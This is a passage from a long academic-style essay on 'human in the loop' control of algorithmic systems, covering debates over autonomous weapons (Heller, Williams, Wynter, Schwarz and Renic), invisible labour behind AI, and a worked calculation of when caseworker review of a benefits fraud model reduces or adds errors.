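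Amoore expects partial accounts from all these places. She doubts that anyone can fully explain an algorithm, or even their own actions. Publishing the source code is not enough, because a learning system's behaviour also depends on its data and on later adjustments. In *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, Guha mentions Amoore's example of an American criminal case in which examining the source code revealed no racial prejudice. In Amoore's view, this could not show that the system was harmless.

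In Dwyer and O'Grady's collection, the geographer Emily Gilbert worries that this emphasis on uncertainty could distract from what algorithms do to people. Armed forces already know that algorithms are complex and unpredictable, and invest in them partly for that reason. Amoore replies that asking who is accountable is important, but that blaming one organisation can let the same technique spread elsewhere. Google employees, for example, protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone video. Amoore calls the protest necessary but insufficient, because it did little to challenge other research on object recognition, including a project funded by Google and the US defence department.

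McElroy makes the more practical objection that Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* often seems remote from campaigns against harmful systems. McElroy points to tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who organised against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition and stopped it. The tenants needed to find and pressure the person who could cancel the plan, not trace everyone who had contributed to the software. Amoore could reply that the vendor was free to sell the system to another landlord, but the tenants had still protected themselves.

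### Distributed agency in military decisions

Researchers on military AI now use similar ideas. Bode argues that AI has introduced "distributed agency", in which the capacity to decide and act comes from the interaction between people and machines. She prefers to discuss agency because debates about human control have tended to focus on the final approval of an attack, even though people also influence the attack when they prepare data or design or test a system.

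Bode places practices on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Software that organises sensor data might leave most of the judgement to an officer, while software that nominates targets leaves less. She recommends that armed forces map their practices on this spectrum, watch which way they are moving, and decide where a shift towards machine agency is unacceptable.

Military institutions have reached some of the same conclusions. In the US Army War College study *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems speed up decisions and also "redistribute cognition across a human-machine network". *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes human judgement moving from the point of action into system design and policy. At intermediate levels of autonomy, operators choose among options a machine has already selected.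 Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* compares this to an orchestra whose conductor stays on the podium while the tempo and cues increasingly come from elsewhere.

A single spectrum can be misleading, however, because different ways of increasing agency are not interchangeable. A benefits office could give its caseworkers more time, show them the whole file or let them cancel a flag. A caseworker with an hour to spare but no access to the letter might still get the family's case wrong. Suchman's idea of a configuration is more useful here because it directs attention to what specifically is missing.

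Hälterlein and Weber (2024) examine one configuration of people and machines in a demonstration program for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to link fighter aircraft, drones and other weapons. In one scenario, drones search for enemy air defences and the operator sees an aerial view of two vehicles. The software has labelled one as a Russian air defence system, with a probability of 83%. Red squares mark what it has classified as a radar and a cannon. Green ticks appear beside the abbreviations for "rules of engagement" and "signals intelligence", and buttons let the operator review or investigate the result.

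The buttons give the operator less control than they seem to. An operator who investigates every object loses most of the speed that the system is supposed to provide, and one who investigates none has to trust the system. The red squares do not show why the software classified a shape as a radar. In a busy street, the software would probably have to select which vehicles to highlight, so someone would need to choose a threshold, and the operator would see only the result of that choice. With a lower threshold, the software would miss fewer targets but highlight more vehicles that are not targets.

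The green tick beside the rules of engagement is the most worrying detail on this screen. If Suchman is right, deciding whether a rule applies to this vehicle, here and now, takes human judgement, but the tick makes it look as though that judgement has already been made.

Hälterlein and Weber conclude that it would be inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for fatal errors made with such a system. They also doubt that operators could have real control even if armed forces gave up the extra speed, partly because nobody can follow in detail how a neural network classifies an image. This doubt goes too far, because an operator with enough time could, without understanding the network, send another drone to look from a different angle and discover that the supposed radar is a water tank.

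### Who would answer to the family?

Suchman, Barad and Amoore do not discuss benefits offices, but their arguments suggest different answers for the family that lost its income.

Anyone using Suchman's approach would look first at the manager who set the pace and whoever designed the screen, because they made good judgement impossible. The caseworker might still have to explain why they did not raise the problem. The family could ask the manager to show that someone had enough time and information to judge their case.

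On Barad's view, the family should also question how the agency describes what happened. If its reply says that "a caseworker decided", the writer has made a cut and should have to justify it, as with the lines that Haraway criticises. This responsibility continues after the payment stops, since each new letter to the family could describe the decision differently.

Besides the engineers and the manager, Amoore would look further back to any earlier caseworkers whose decisions helped train the model. Each of these people could give a partial account of why an honest family looked suspicious. Other claimants are also part of the explanation, because the model used patterns in their data to assess this family.

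Amoore's approach would probably reveal the most about where the mistake came from, but it may lead to a caseworker who left years ago and cannot restore anyone's income. Suchman's leads more quickly to people who can change something, and Barad's is most useful if the agency uses its records to shift attention onto the caseworker. None of the three explains how to divide compensation between the vendor and the agency, and critics worry that spreading agency so widely lets individuals escape responsibility.

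The agency could combine the three approaches by giving one official the job of answering the family. That official would collect accounts from the vendor, the manager and the caseworker, and correct the record if it left any of them out. The official would need the power to make the vendor reply and to restore the payments while the family waited.

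## Who counts as the human, among reviewers and among those judged

An official who answered the family could gather accounts from everyone who shaped the decision, but the family would still have had no part in it. Some critics think this exclusion is typical of debates about human control. They argue that "the human" in these debates means a particular kind of person, and that the phrase "human in the loop" hides both the people a system judges and many of the workers who keep it running.

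### The "meaningful human"

People who discuss "meaningful human control" usually argue about what makes control meaningful. In *Locating LAWS*, an article on lethal autonomous weapon systems, Williams (2021) argues that they should first ask who counts as a "meaningful human". Without some idea of what a human being is and what a human life involves, nobody can say what control is for or judge whether there is enough of it.

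One of the article's anonymous referees, who had long taken part in the UN weapons talks, said that the talks make no prior assumptions about the human. Williams takes this as a sign that the debate is narrow. That would be a weak argument by itself, because it treats every denial as evidence, but he also looks for the assumptions in three bodies of writing.

Like Cold War governments, writers on security mostly worry about arms races and crises that run out of control. They would trust a weapon to a calm strategist who can weigh military, legal and diplomatic risks under pressure. Williams objects that these writers use history selectively, crediting the great powers with keeping the peace since 1945 but leaving out the millions who died in proxy wars, coups and dictatorships, as well as Europe's earlier use of force to colonise and enslave people.

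Lawyers treat the human as an individual who has rights, makes choices and can answer for them. They often ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the laws of war better than a soldier does. Williams points out that the states most likely to use such weapons also write, administer and enforce those laws. Civilians who live where the attacks happen can therefore hold the attacker to account only through other people's institutions.

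Williams says that engineers prize unemotional calculation, and he quotes a robotics professor and former navy pilot who complains of "debates filled with emotional rhetoric". But machines can calculate without emotion better than anyone. Williams cites Heather Roff's argument that by this standard all humans look "weak, incapable and emotional", a description that men have long applied to women. People who defend human control by praising cool rationality may therefore give others a reason to remove the human.

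According to Williams, the person all these writers imagine is Western, rational, white and male. By this he means an ideal of good judgement, so a woman or a Kenyan officer could fill the role by reasoning in the approved way.

The debate leaves out the people who live where Williams expects armed forces to use autonomous weapons. Many of them have already lived under drones, in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Williams found no interest in asking them which tasks might suit such weapons, or how much military advantage an attacker should give up for better control. He mentions one paper that criticizes the debate for overlooking the people the weapons will affect, but the people it refers to are the soldiers who would use them.

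Ukraine's reported use of loitering munitions makes his expectation about where armed forces would use these weapons look too narrow, but his point about whom the experts consult doesn't depend on where the weapons are used.

Williams also separates his argument from the claim that autonomous weapons, or the rules for them, are neocolonial, on which he takes no position. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does take one, calling weapons "tools of colonial and imperial power" and expecting fully autonomous ones to do disproportionate harm to marginalised groups. Williams would object to how a treaty was written if nobody had asked the inhabitants of poor countries what it should contain, even if it protected those countries very well.

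As an alternative, he points to Daoist, Confucian and Andean thought, in which a person's moral standing comes from relationships with other people and sometimes with the rest of nature. A similar idea matters in the family's benefits case. The model treats each household as a separate economic unit, so it counts money from a relative as income. In a family whose members routinely support one another, the same money is part of a long exchange of help. The model's designers could have made this mistake without disliking such families, just by taking their own idea of a household for granted.

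Williams's contrast between Western and other thought is too broad, though. Suchman and Barad also think that people's capacities depend on their relationships, and both work in Western universities. He is also inconsistent, because he insists that researchers cannot know in advance what people living under drones think about control, yet suggests that autonomous weapons threaten relational ways of life at the deepest level. Some of those people might have more ordinary concerns, such as compensation for a destroyed house.

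### Wynter's "Man" and the killer robot

Lauren Wilcox brings race into the argument in "No Humans in the Loop: Killer Robots, Race and AI", a chapter in the 2023 collection *Feminist AI*. Johnson (2025), in a review also called *Feminist AI*, cites the chapter as an example of the book's work on what we mean by "human". Harrison, in another review with the same title, groups it with chapters that use military history to explore why people associate technology with masculinity.

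The chapter's title recalls "No Humans Involved", an open letter that the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter published in 1994. Wynter was responding to a news report that officials in Los Angeles used the abbreviation "N.H.I.", for "no humans involved", in cases concerning the rights of jobless young Black men. The officials' idea of who counted as human was narrower than membership of the species.

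Wynter calls this narrower idea "Man". In her view, Western thinkers took one kind of person, roughly the rational, self-supporting European man, and treated him as the human being in general. Everyone else then appeared as a failed or incomplete version of him. She calls such pictures "genres" of being human, which suggests that Man is one among several. In *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, Aradau and Bunz use her phrase to argue that a sharp distinction between humans and machines can obscure the distinctions people draw among themselves.

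Every official in Los Angeles who wrote "N.H.I." ("no humans involved") was a human in the loop. The risk with the phrase "human in the loop" is that it can lead people to ask whether a human or a machine decided. If a human did, they may feel reassured and not ask how that human sees the person being judged.

*Embodying Algorithmic War* (Wilcox, 2017) discusses the 2010 killings in Uruzgan, which Suchman also examines. Both supporters and critics of drones often picture the operator as a rational person sifting information, so a massacre looks like a failure to be rational enough. Drawing on Haraway and Hayles, Wilcox rejects the idea that data and machine intelligence take decisions away from humans. She treats drone warfare as "embodied", shaped by what people see and feel as well as by algorithms. On this view, adding a calmer reviewer would not be enough, because investigators would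 also need to ask why the people on the ground looked like a threat.

The conference paper *Gender, Race and the Contested Politics of the Human* (2026) uses Wynter to examine the figure of the killer robot. It argues that this figure stands in for a vast system of people and machines that turns certain humans into targets. It also finds an "uneasy and uncanny resemblance" between the robot and the enslaved person, because owners have treated both as property that works, and connects the terror of killer robots with the fear of becoming an object.

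This is an interpretation of what people imagine, so it cannot show whether a particular weapon selects its targets by race. But it suggests why a promise to keep humans in charge may reassure some people less than others, since humans were in charge of slavery and wrote laws that made other humans into property.

### The workers behind the machine

The phrase "human in the loop" also leaves out the people whose work goes into the machine. Feminist scholars first used the idea of invisible labour to describe work such as cooking, cleaning and childcare, which others depend on but seldom count as work. Researchers later applied the idea to technology. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, connects invisible labour with gender, disability and migration. One of its examples is the mostly female workforce that assembled core memory, an early form of computer memory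 made by threading wires through tiny magnetic rings.

Machine learning also depends on hidden work. Aradau and Bunz describe the millions of people, mostly in the global South, who clean and label the data that models learn from. They cite an estimate that 17% of workers on web-based platforms are migrants. Some refugees who do this work struggle to collect their wages because PayPal does not operate in certain countries. The 4,000 Google employees who protested against Project Maven became well known, but data labellers mostly remain unseen. A model can therefore incorporate thousands of judgements about what a picture shows, made by people who would not be called reviewers.

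*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) explains Astra Taylor's term "fauxtomation", which refers to apparently automatic processes that rely on hidden human effort. According to *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), Lilly Irani traced how people describe such work as a temporary need that engineers will soon remove.

In *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, Banerjee and Hamza (2026) criticise Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for answering a question about AI's energy use by saying "It takes a lot of energy to train a human". Bekey made much the same comparison between people and machines in 1969. Banerjee and Hamza object that Altman is judging a person and a rack of servers by the same standard of efficiency, and they think that standard is applied most brutally in AI supply chains.

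Other hidden workers deal with a system's decisions after it has made them. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean minibus-style service that pools passengers who are going in similar directions. Software decides whom to pick up, in what order and by which route. The drivers carry out its decisions in front of passengers who may be annoyed by them. Sohn and colleagues found four kinds of work that the drivers' job descriptions barely mention:

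- **Anticipating trouble.** When a detour appears on the screen, one driver starts watching the passenger's face in the mirror.
- **Absorbing frustration.** Another apologises for delays as if he or she had caused them, because otherwise passengers might delete the app.
- **Explaining.** Drivers have little access to the software's reasons, so they work out a plausible explanation from experience.
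- **Adjusting.** They take shortcuts or stop closer to where a passenger wants to go. One admitted to speeding to make up lost time.

In these cases the software had worked as its designers intended, making a decision that benefited the passengers as a group, but an individual passenger disliked the result. The drivers were therefore not correcting errors, and they had no power to approve or reject the route. Even so, passengers saw them as representing the service and could give them bad ratings, which counted in their evaluations. If a driver left the route to calm a passenger down, the system's log might record the deviation without the reason, so skilled work could look like disobedience.

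Twelve of the 16 drivers were men, and their average age was about 58. The feminist idea of invisible labour fits them because their work includes soothing people and taking the blame for things they did not choose.

Other workers do correct a system's failures, and the machine may then get the credit for their work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* describes research at two waste-handling sites. The researchers use the word "patchwork" for the constant adjusting, troubleshooting and repairing that workers do to fill the gap between what people claim an AI system can do and what it actually does. The better workers are at this, the harder it is for an outsider to see the gap.

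The benefits office could make the same mistake with its statistics. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 out of every 100 families, and caseworkers catch 15 of these errors by making phone calls during their lunch breaks, so five families wrongly lose their income. If the agency counts only wrongly stopped payments, it will report that "the system" makes five mistakes per 100 families, although the model made 20. The manager might then decide that such a reliable system needs fewer caseworkers. If no one were left to make the calls, 20 families would wrongly lose their income instead of five.

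This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since these caseworkers would get no credit for successes they brought about. The same caseworker could be in both positions, rescuing fifteen families without credit and then getting the blame for the sixteenth.

One remedy would be to record caseworkers' corrections as a list of what the model got wrong, without measuring each caseworker, and to give everyone time for calls during the working day. Sohn and colleagues warn against turning this kind of work into more metrics and surveillance, and their warning applies to caseworkers too. If the manager timed every phone call, caseworkers might stop making them.

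### Whose knowledge sets the rules

Who the human is might matter in two ways. A reviewer's background might change their decisions, or the rules might favour some people's knowledge no matter who applies them.

An office could test the first question empirically by giving the same files to caseworkers from different backgrounds and comparing their decisions. The results might vary by task. Background probably matters more when judging whether a family arrangement is plausible than when checking whether someone has signed a form.

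Williams makes the second claim, which could be true even if every caseworker reached the same decision. Staff learn what counts as evidence from their training, their screens and their managers. If the office accepts payslips but not letters between relatives, caseworkers of every background may stop the payment.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) reports on Amazon warehouse workers who are monitored by a tracking system. Nearly all of them said the system often fails to reflect what they do, partly because it malfunctions. One said it had logged them out while they were working. Too much recorded "time off task" can bring a warning or a penalty. To get an error corrected, workers have to account for their own time, and the outcome depends largely on the manager's discretion.

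A manager who can overrule the tracking system is a human check on it, and one who used to pack boxes might well be more willing to believe the worker. But the worker would still have to prove the record wrong, because someone designed the process so that the record stands unless a person can disprove it. That choice affects every worker, whatever the manager's background.

The reviewer and the rules can both matter. A sympathetic manager can protect a worker from a bad rule, and an unsympathetic one can make a good rule useless. Evidence about one therefore doesn't settle questions about the other. For example, a study that found no difference between male and female reviewers would not show that the rules they applied were fair to women.

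### Would more diverse reviewers help?

If the human in the loop is usually a certain kind of person, Williams doubts that hiring other kinds of people would be a sufficient remedy. His best evidence is the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates from Sri Lanka, Brazil, Cuba and South Africa take part, and Venezuela has spoken for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They often disagree with Western governments about what to do, but they argue mainly about compliance with the laws of war and human rights law, in the same terms as everyone else. Williams thinks that including a wider range of speakers has not broadened the ideas about the human in these talks.

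Aradau and Bunz describe a similar problem in face recognition. In Faces in the Wild, a photograph collection that researchers long used as a standard test, 70% of the faces were male and 80% were white. Adding more photographs of women and people of colour would probably help software recognise them. Ramon Amaro objects that engineers would still assume that everyone should be detectable by a machine, and would still rely on existing ideas of which features mark someone's race or gender. Better recognition could also harm the people it now includes, if the police use it to watch them more closely.

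Not all feminists share these doubts. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Women and International Law*, uses liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism to reconsider which humans take part in controlling weapons and which are absent. Liberal feminists have traditionally campaigned for women's equal participation in existing institutions, so they have more reason to value diversity among reviewers for its own sake.

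The critics are right that new reviewers can't repair a system whose rules they can't change, but they may undervalue what a good reviewer can do in the meantime. If one caseworker recognises the repayments and cancels the flag, the family can buy food this month, whereas changing how the agency thinks about households might take years. Still, it would be a mistake to change only who the reviewers are. An agency that advertised its diverse reviewers while giving them the same six minutes and the same incomplete screen would be using them only for appearances.

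Williams's own, more demanding proposal is that researchers work with the people most likely to face autonomous weapons and follow their lead. He calls an expert who does this a "rearguard intellectual", a term from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. Before buying a model, a benefits agency could similarly ask claimants what regular transfers usually mean in their families, and give them a say in what evidence a caseworker must look at before stopping a payment. This matters most for groups officials already suspect, such as the families with immigrant backgrounds caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

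Claimants disagree with one another, the most confident tend to speak for the rest, and a few may want rules that make fraud easier. These are reasons to consult claimants carefully, and they apply to consulting engineers and managers as well.

### Why the excluded might keep the word "human"

A universalist, who thinks everyone has the same basic rights, could reply that excluded people need the word "human" most. A villager in the path of another country's weapons may have little to appeal to except being human, while a wealthy citizen with a good lawyer has other protection. If critics persuade everyone that "the human" is merely a Western invention, the people they want to help could be the first to suffer.

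The states Williams discusses give this reply some support. Venezuela's paper for the Non-Aligned Movement called for a legally binding agreement and accountability for violations of the law involving weapons. Williams thinks such statements show how narrow the debate is. A universalist could say that these governments chose the language of law and rights because it lets weaker states make demands on stronger ones.

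Complaints about exclusion often depend on the same language. Chatham House's *A History of Racial Bias in the Use of Lethal Force* lists what it calls human rights violations committed with impunity: police killings of Black people, Western war crimes and governments' refusal to compensate the victims of slavery. These examples don't support the view that people will necessarily use force more fairly than machines. But the complaint is that governments failed to apply a standard that covers everyone, and without such a standard it would be hard to say what they did wrong.

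Wynter also wants to keep the concept of the human. The subtitle of her best-known essay (2003) includes "Towards the Human, After Man". She objects that one group has passed itself off as all of humanity, and a universalist can accept that objection.

A universalist can defend every person's right to protection without believing that reviewers are wise or impartial. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who has criticised how opponents of autonomous weapons use the concept of the human. It disagrees with Heller about the weapons but welcomes his reminder that the people who fight wars are "cognitively and morally flawed". It still maintains that the human must remain central to the debate.

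Williams answers part of this by arguing that governments are not the same as the people who live under drones, and that diplomats learn to speak in terms that are accepted in the talks. He complains that researchers in Pakistan have interpreted people's experiences of drones through the categories of international law, as though those categories made the experiences meaningful. He also notes that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, drew on *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people are human through their relationships with others. But Heyns used it only to support an existing right to dignity, and did not ask whether it might change how we think about rights.

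The universalist is right about who deserves protection, but as Williams points out, this does not settle who decides what protection requires. The family in the benefits office has the same right to a fair hearing as anyone else. But if the hearing accepts only payslips and bank contracts as evidence, that right will do little for people who lend money to relatives on trust.

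## The case for taking the person out of the loop

One objection to defending human control by praising calm reason is that people in battle are seldom calm. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, develops this objection in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger in check and always does what he means to do, and that no such soldier exists. Heller expects that machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than real soldiers. If they do, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths.

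### The soldier who has not slept

Human Rights Watch described a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a soldier would recognise her fear and their game, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that the main question is whether the guns are real, which is a matter of recognising objects. He concedes that if the toys looked real and the mother didn't shout anything clear, a person would understand the scene better than a machine.

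Heller then makes the soldier a new recruit who has been awake for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. The soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex. Heller says that people who are able to make the right judgement may still not make it.

He supports this with dozens of psychological studies. In one, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a mentally demanding task became 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. In another, high anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%. In a third, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxious officers made the wrong choice almost 20% of the time, nearly double the rate of calmer officers. Training seems to help little. Experienced naval officers who assessed approaching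 aircraft in a simulation showed the same biases as trainees, and researchers working for the American and Canadian armed forces were pessimistic about removing such biases.

These are mostly simulations, and they probably understate the fear of real combat. They give good reason to doubt that real soldiers match the ideal, but they do not measure how a machine would perform in the same situation.

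Heller also thinks the laws of war require less insight into other people's minds than critics suppose. Soldiers may attack someone in enemy uniform whatever that person intends, and must spare someone who raises their hands, even if they suspect the surrender is a trick. Both rules depend on things an observer can see. Heller accepts that machines will find it harder to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, because they would have to estimate the military advantage of an attack. But he argues that soldiers are bad at this too, and that a more accurate weapon leaves less accidental harm to weigh.

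### His answers on moral judgement and dignity

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons however well they performed, because they think a decision to kill requires moral judgement, which only people have. Heller answers that people make that decision when they give the weapon a rule and send it out. In his view the weapon only applies the rule, which might be to fire when a camera image matches a database with more than 95% probability.

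The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a more careful version of the objection, which is that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon intends to destroy a kind of target somewhere in an area but does not intend each particular attack. Heller points out that this has long been true of other weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and soldiers sometimes fire at a suspected position just to see whether anyone fires back.

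Heller's answer works best when people write the rule themselves. If a neural network has learned from examples what counts as a match, no one may know exactly what the rule is, which was Matthias's worry about learning machines. The commander has still decided to use force, but the weapon may attack people the commander never meant to include. Heller could reply that artillery shells also hit the wrong people, but his argument would then depend on how often each weapon goes wrong rather than on who made the decision.

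According to the dignity argument, a machine treats its victim as an object. Heyns (2017) called this "death by algorithm" in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*. Heller replies that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than a machine would. He adds that most drone strikes have targeted groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without anyone knowing their names. Victims would also usually be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had fired the missile. If they could, some might prefer the machine, since it would not kill them out of racial hatred and might kill them more quickly.

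A critic can accept all of this and conclude that high-altitude bombing is wrong too. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong whatever the results, but he argues that such a person would have to reject a weapon that killed fewer civilians, and that few people hold that view consistently. Duncan Purves and two colleagues, who object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, allow that cutting expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection. Heller goes further and argues that a state would have a legal duty to use such a weapon if it could reduce civilian deaths by doing so.

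### Putting the judgement before the battle

Heller thinks people should still make judgments, but earlier in the process. He takes this idea from Mary Cummings, the robotics professor and former navy pilot whose complaint about "emotional rhetoric" Williams quotes. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". A senior person would certify that a target is lawful under stated conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

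Two disasters show why Cummings divides the work this way. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had little time, and one investigation found 130 contributing human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The pilot could have done little to prevent this, because the wrong coordinates came from faulty maps and a poor review. Cummings concludes that for fixed targets, the judgement that matters is made when someone approves the target. After that, a Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a well-mapped building from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot can. She wanted to keep people in control for moving targets, because computer vision in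 2019 was too unreliable.

Heller adds that people who program and launch a weapon have time to think, consult others and check their reasoning, whereas someone supervising it in battle does not. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues for keeping human control but calling it "mindful" instead of "meaningful", because "meaningful" is too vague and contentious. Mindful control would be based on deliberate and conscious judgement about the use of force.

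The embassy bombing counts against certification, because the planners had plenty of time and still chose the wrong building. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says the line of accountability is at least clear. But unlike a frightened soldier's mistake, which is limited to that soldier's actions, a mistake in certifying a weapon could be repeated in every attack the weapon makes.

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that people can control a machine even when nobody can intervene after its release. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), he describes a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's needs, so it seems to fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.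 Wood says the owner was still in control of it and is at fault for forgetting the colleague.

In the same way, a commander can limit what a weapon may attack and the conditions of its use. Wood calls a system that carries out its user's purposes within such limits "will-extending", and contrasts it with a "will-offloading" one. On this account, the manager of the benefits office controls the fraud model by choosing its threshold, and must answer for not having thought about families who lend each other money. That seems to hold the right person responsible, but like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, it gives the family little protection. Wood also assumes that states and companies are trying in good faith to obey the law.

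### What a veto can and cannot do

Heller's evidence is mostly about people who do the shooting, so it supports replacing soldiers more strongly than it supports removing a person who can only refuse. Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags 20 honest families, and payments stop only when a caseworker approves. A careful caseworker will keep some of those families from losing their income. A careless one will let all 20 lose it, but no caseworker can add other families to the list.

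Giving people the power to refuse can still do harm. A caseworker may let real fraud continue, and an officer who hesitates may let through a missile that kills civilians. An agency might also buy a worse model because it expects caseworkers to catch the mistakes, as Green fears. Heller's main objection is practical. Supervisors tend to trust machines too much or too little, and he thinks nobody will be able to follow a swarm of fast weapons. If so, human approval would become useless in such battles, or would slow the weapons so much that armies stopped requiring it. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that approval causes deaths, and it would not apply to a benefits office, which can wait a day.

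### The reply from Schwarz and Renic

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, political theorist Elke Schwarz and ethicist Neil Renic deny that the critics' case depends on humans being good. What matters to them is that a soldier can understand what it means to kill someone, even when firing at an area without knowing who is there. A machine does not understand the value of a life or the horror of a violent death. They argue that the laws of war developed for flawed people who have that understanding.

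Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks why such understanding would make war less violent. He suspects the argument depends on mercy and doubts mercy does much good. His earlier article discusses British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German enjoying the spring weather and chose to scare him away. Their sergeant was angry because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

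Understanding could also matter because someone who knows what killing means can be asked to justify it, whether or not they are merciful. This was much of the case for having a named person. But the officer who certifies a target also knows what killing means, so Schwarz and Renic would have to show that this understanding must be present at the moment of the attack, and they mostly assert it without argument.

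They also object that Heller measures people by the standards of machines. He lists human biases as an engineer might list faults, and treats parts of the law as "little more than object recognition". Heller answers that he is only reporting what psychologists have found. He is more convincing than his critics about shooting people who are surrendering, because that is a failure by any human standard. The objection is stronger for judgements about excessive harm, because there is no agreed answer for scoring either a person or a machine.

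Schwarz and Renic's last objection is that Heller compares real people with imagined machines. He cited a system that recognised objects with 94.78% accuracy, and another that identified some weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced the first figure to company material, where it referred to photographs of consumer goods. The second came from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

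Even a true accuracy of 95% might not be good enough. Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the armed people and 95% of the unarmed ones. It would correctly flag 19 people and wrongly flag 49, so most of the people it flagged would be unarmed.

### What machines can do now

Heller accepts that companies exaggerate and that machines may not yet be better than soldiers at these tasks. He calls his view a prediction that could turn out to be false. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do in that kind of combat. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but might take decades to meet it in crowded cities, or never do so.

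Much of the critics' evidence is out of date. Cummings cited a network that misidentified vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side, and judged driverless cars deeply flawed at recognising objects, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic. Schwarz and Renic cite research from 2019 to 2024 and say that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings. That is hard to maintain now that a single model can describe a scene, translate speech and carry out long tasks on a computer. Heller was also too cautious. In 2023 he thought common sense would probably require a general intelligence still decades away, but a current model given clear video and the mother's words could probably tell that her children were playing.

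Success at these tasks does not show that a weapon would work in smoke, with damaged sensors, against an enemy trying to deceive it. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law article, still calls the question of whether autonomous weapons can outperform people an "ongoing debate" and takes no side. Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, points out that good figures on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking too. She thinks it is more useful to ask how armed forces arrange people and machines to work together, which is close to Suchman's idea of a configuration. Heller agrees that this needs study, and says we want people in the loop if we cannot trust the weapons and out of it if we can.

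### The same ideal rejected for opposite reasons

Heller and the feminist critics reject the same idealized picture of the human decision-maker. Haraway denies that anyone sees everything from no particular position, and Williams doubts the calm strategist whom writers on security admire. Heller cites Williams in support but concludes that machines should replace people wherever machines perform better, while Williams wants the people who live under the weapons to help decide what control is for.

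Heller, Suchman and Williams disagree about whether people can settle in advance what counts as a correct decision, and then score humans and machines against it. Heller thinks they can for most of the laws of war, because anyone can see a uniform or a white flag. Suchman thinks no rule determines how it applies in a given situation, so someone has to judge each one, and Williams asks who wrote the standard. Heller's premise is plausible for a submarine in an empty ocean, but much less so in a region where many farmers own rifles and it is hard to know what carrying one means.

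The premise also applies to the people who check the test. Heller's certifiers are calmer than soldiers, but they too judge from a particular point of view. If the officials who mark the benefits agency's test cases count every regular transfer as wages, the model can pass the test and still be wrong about the family. Removing the caseworker would take away one of the few people who could notice that the official answers were wrong, although it would not cause that mistake.

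## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Human review can increase the total number of mistakes, even if caseworkers catch most of the machine's errors, because they can also reject correct flags.

Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 families and 50 of them are honest. Caseworkers cancel 60% of the 50 wrong flags, which removes 30 errors. They also cancel 5% of the 950 correct flags, which adds about 48. The total number of errors rises from 50 to about 68.

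### When review reduces errors

Review reduces the total number of errors only if this condition holds:

**error rate × share of errors caught > rate of right answers × share of right answers overturned**

In the example, caseworkers correctly cancel 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 of all flags and wrongly cancel 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so review adds more errors than it removes. To break even, they could wrongly cancel only about 3% of the correct flags.

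The result depends on the machine as well as the reviewers. The table shows what happens if the same caseworkers, who catch 60% of errors and overturn 5% of correct answers, review flags from better and worse models.

| Wrong flags per 1,000 | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

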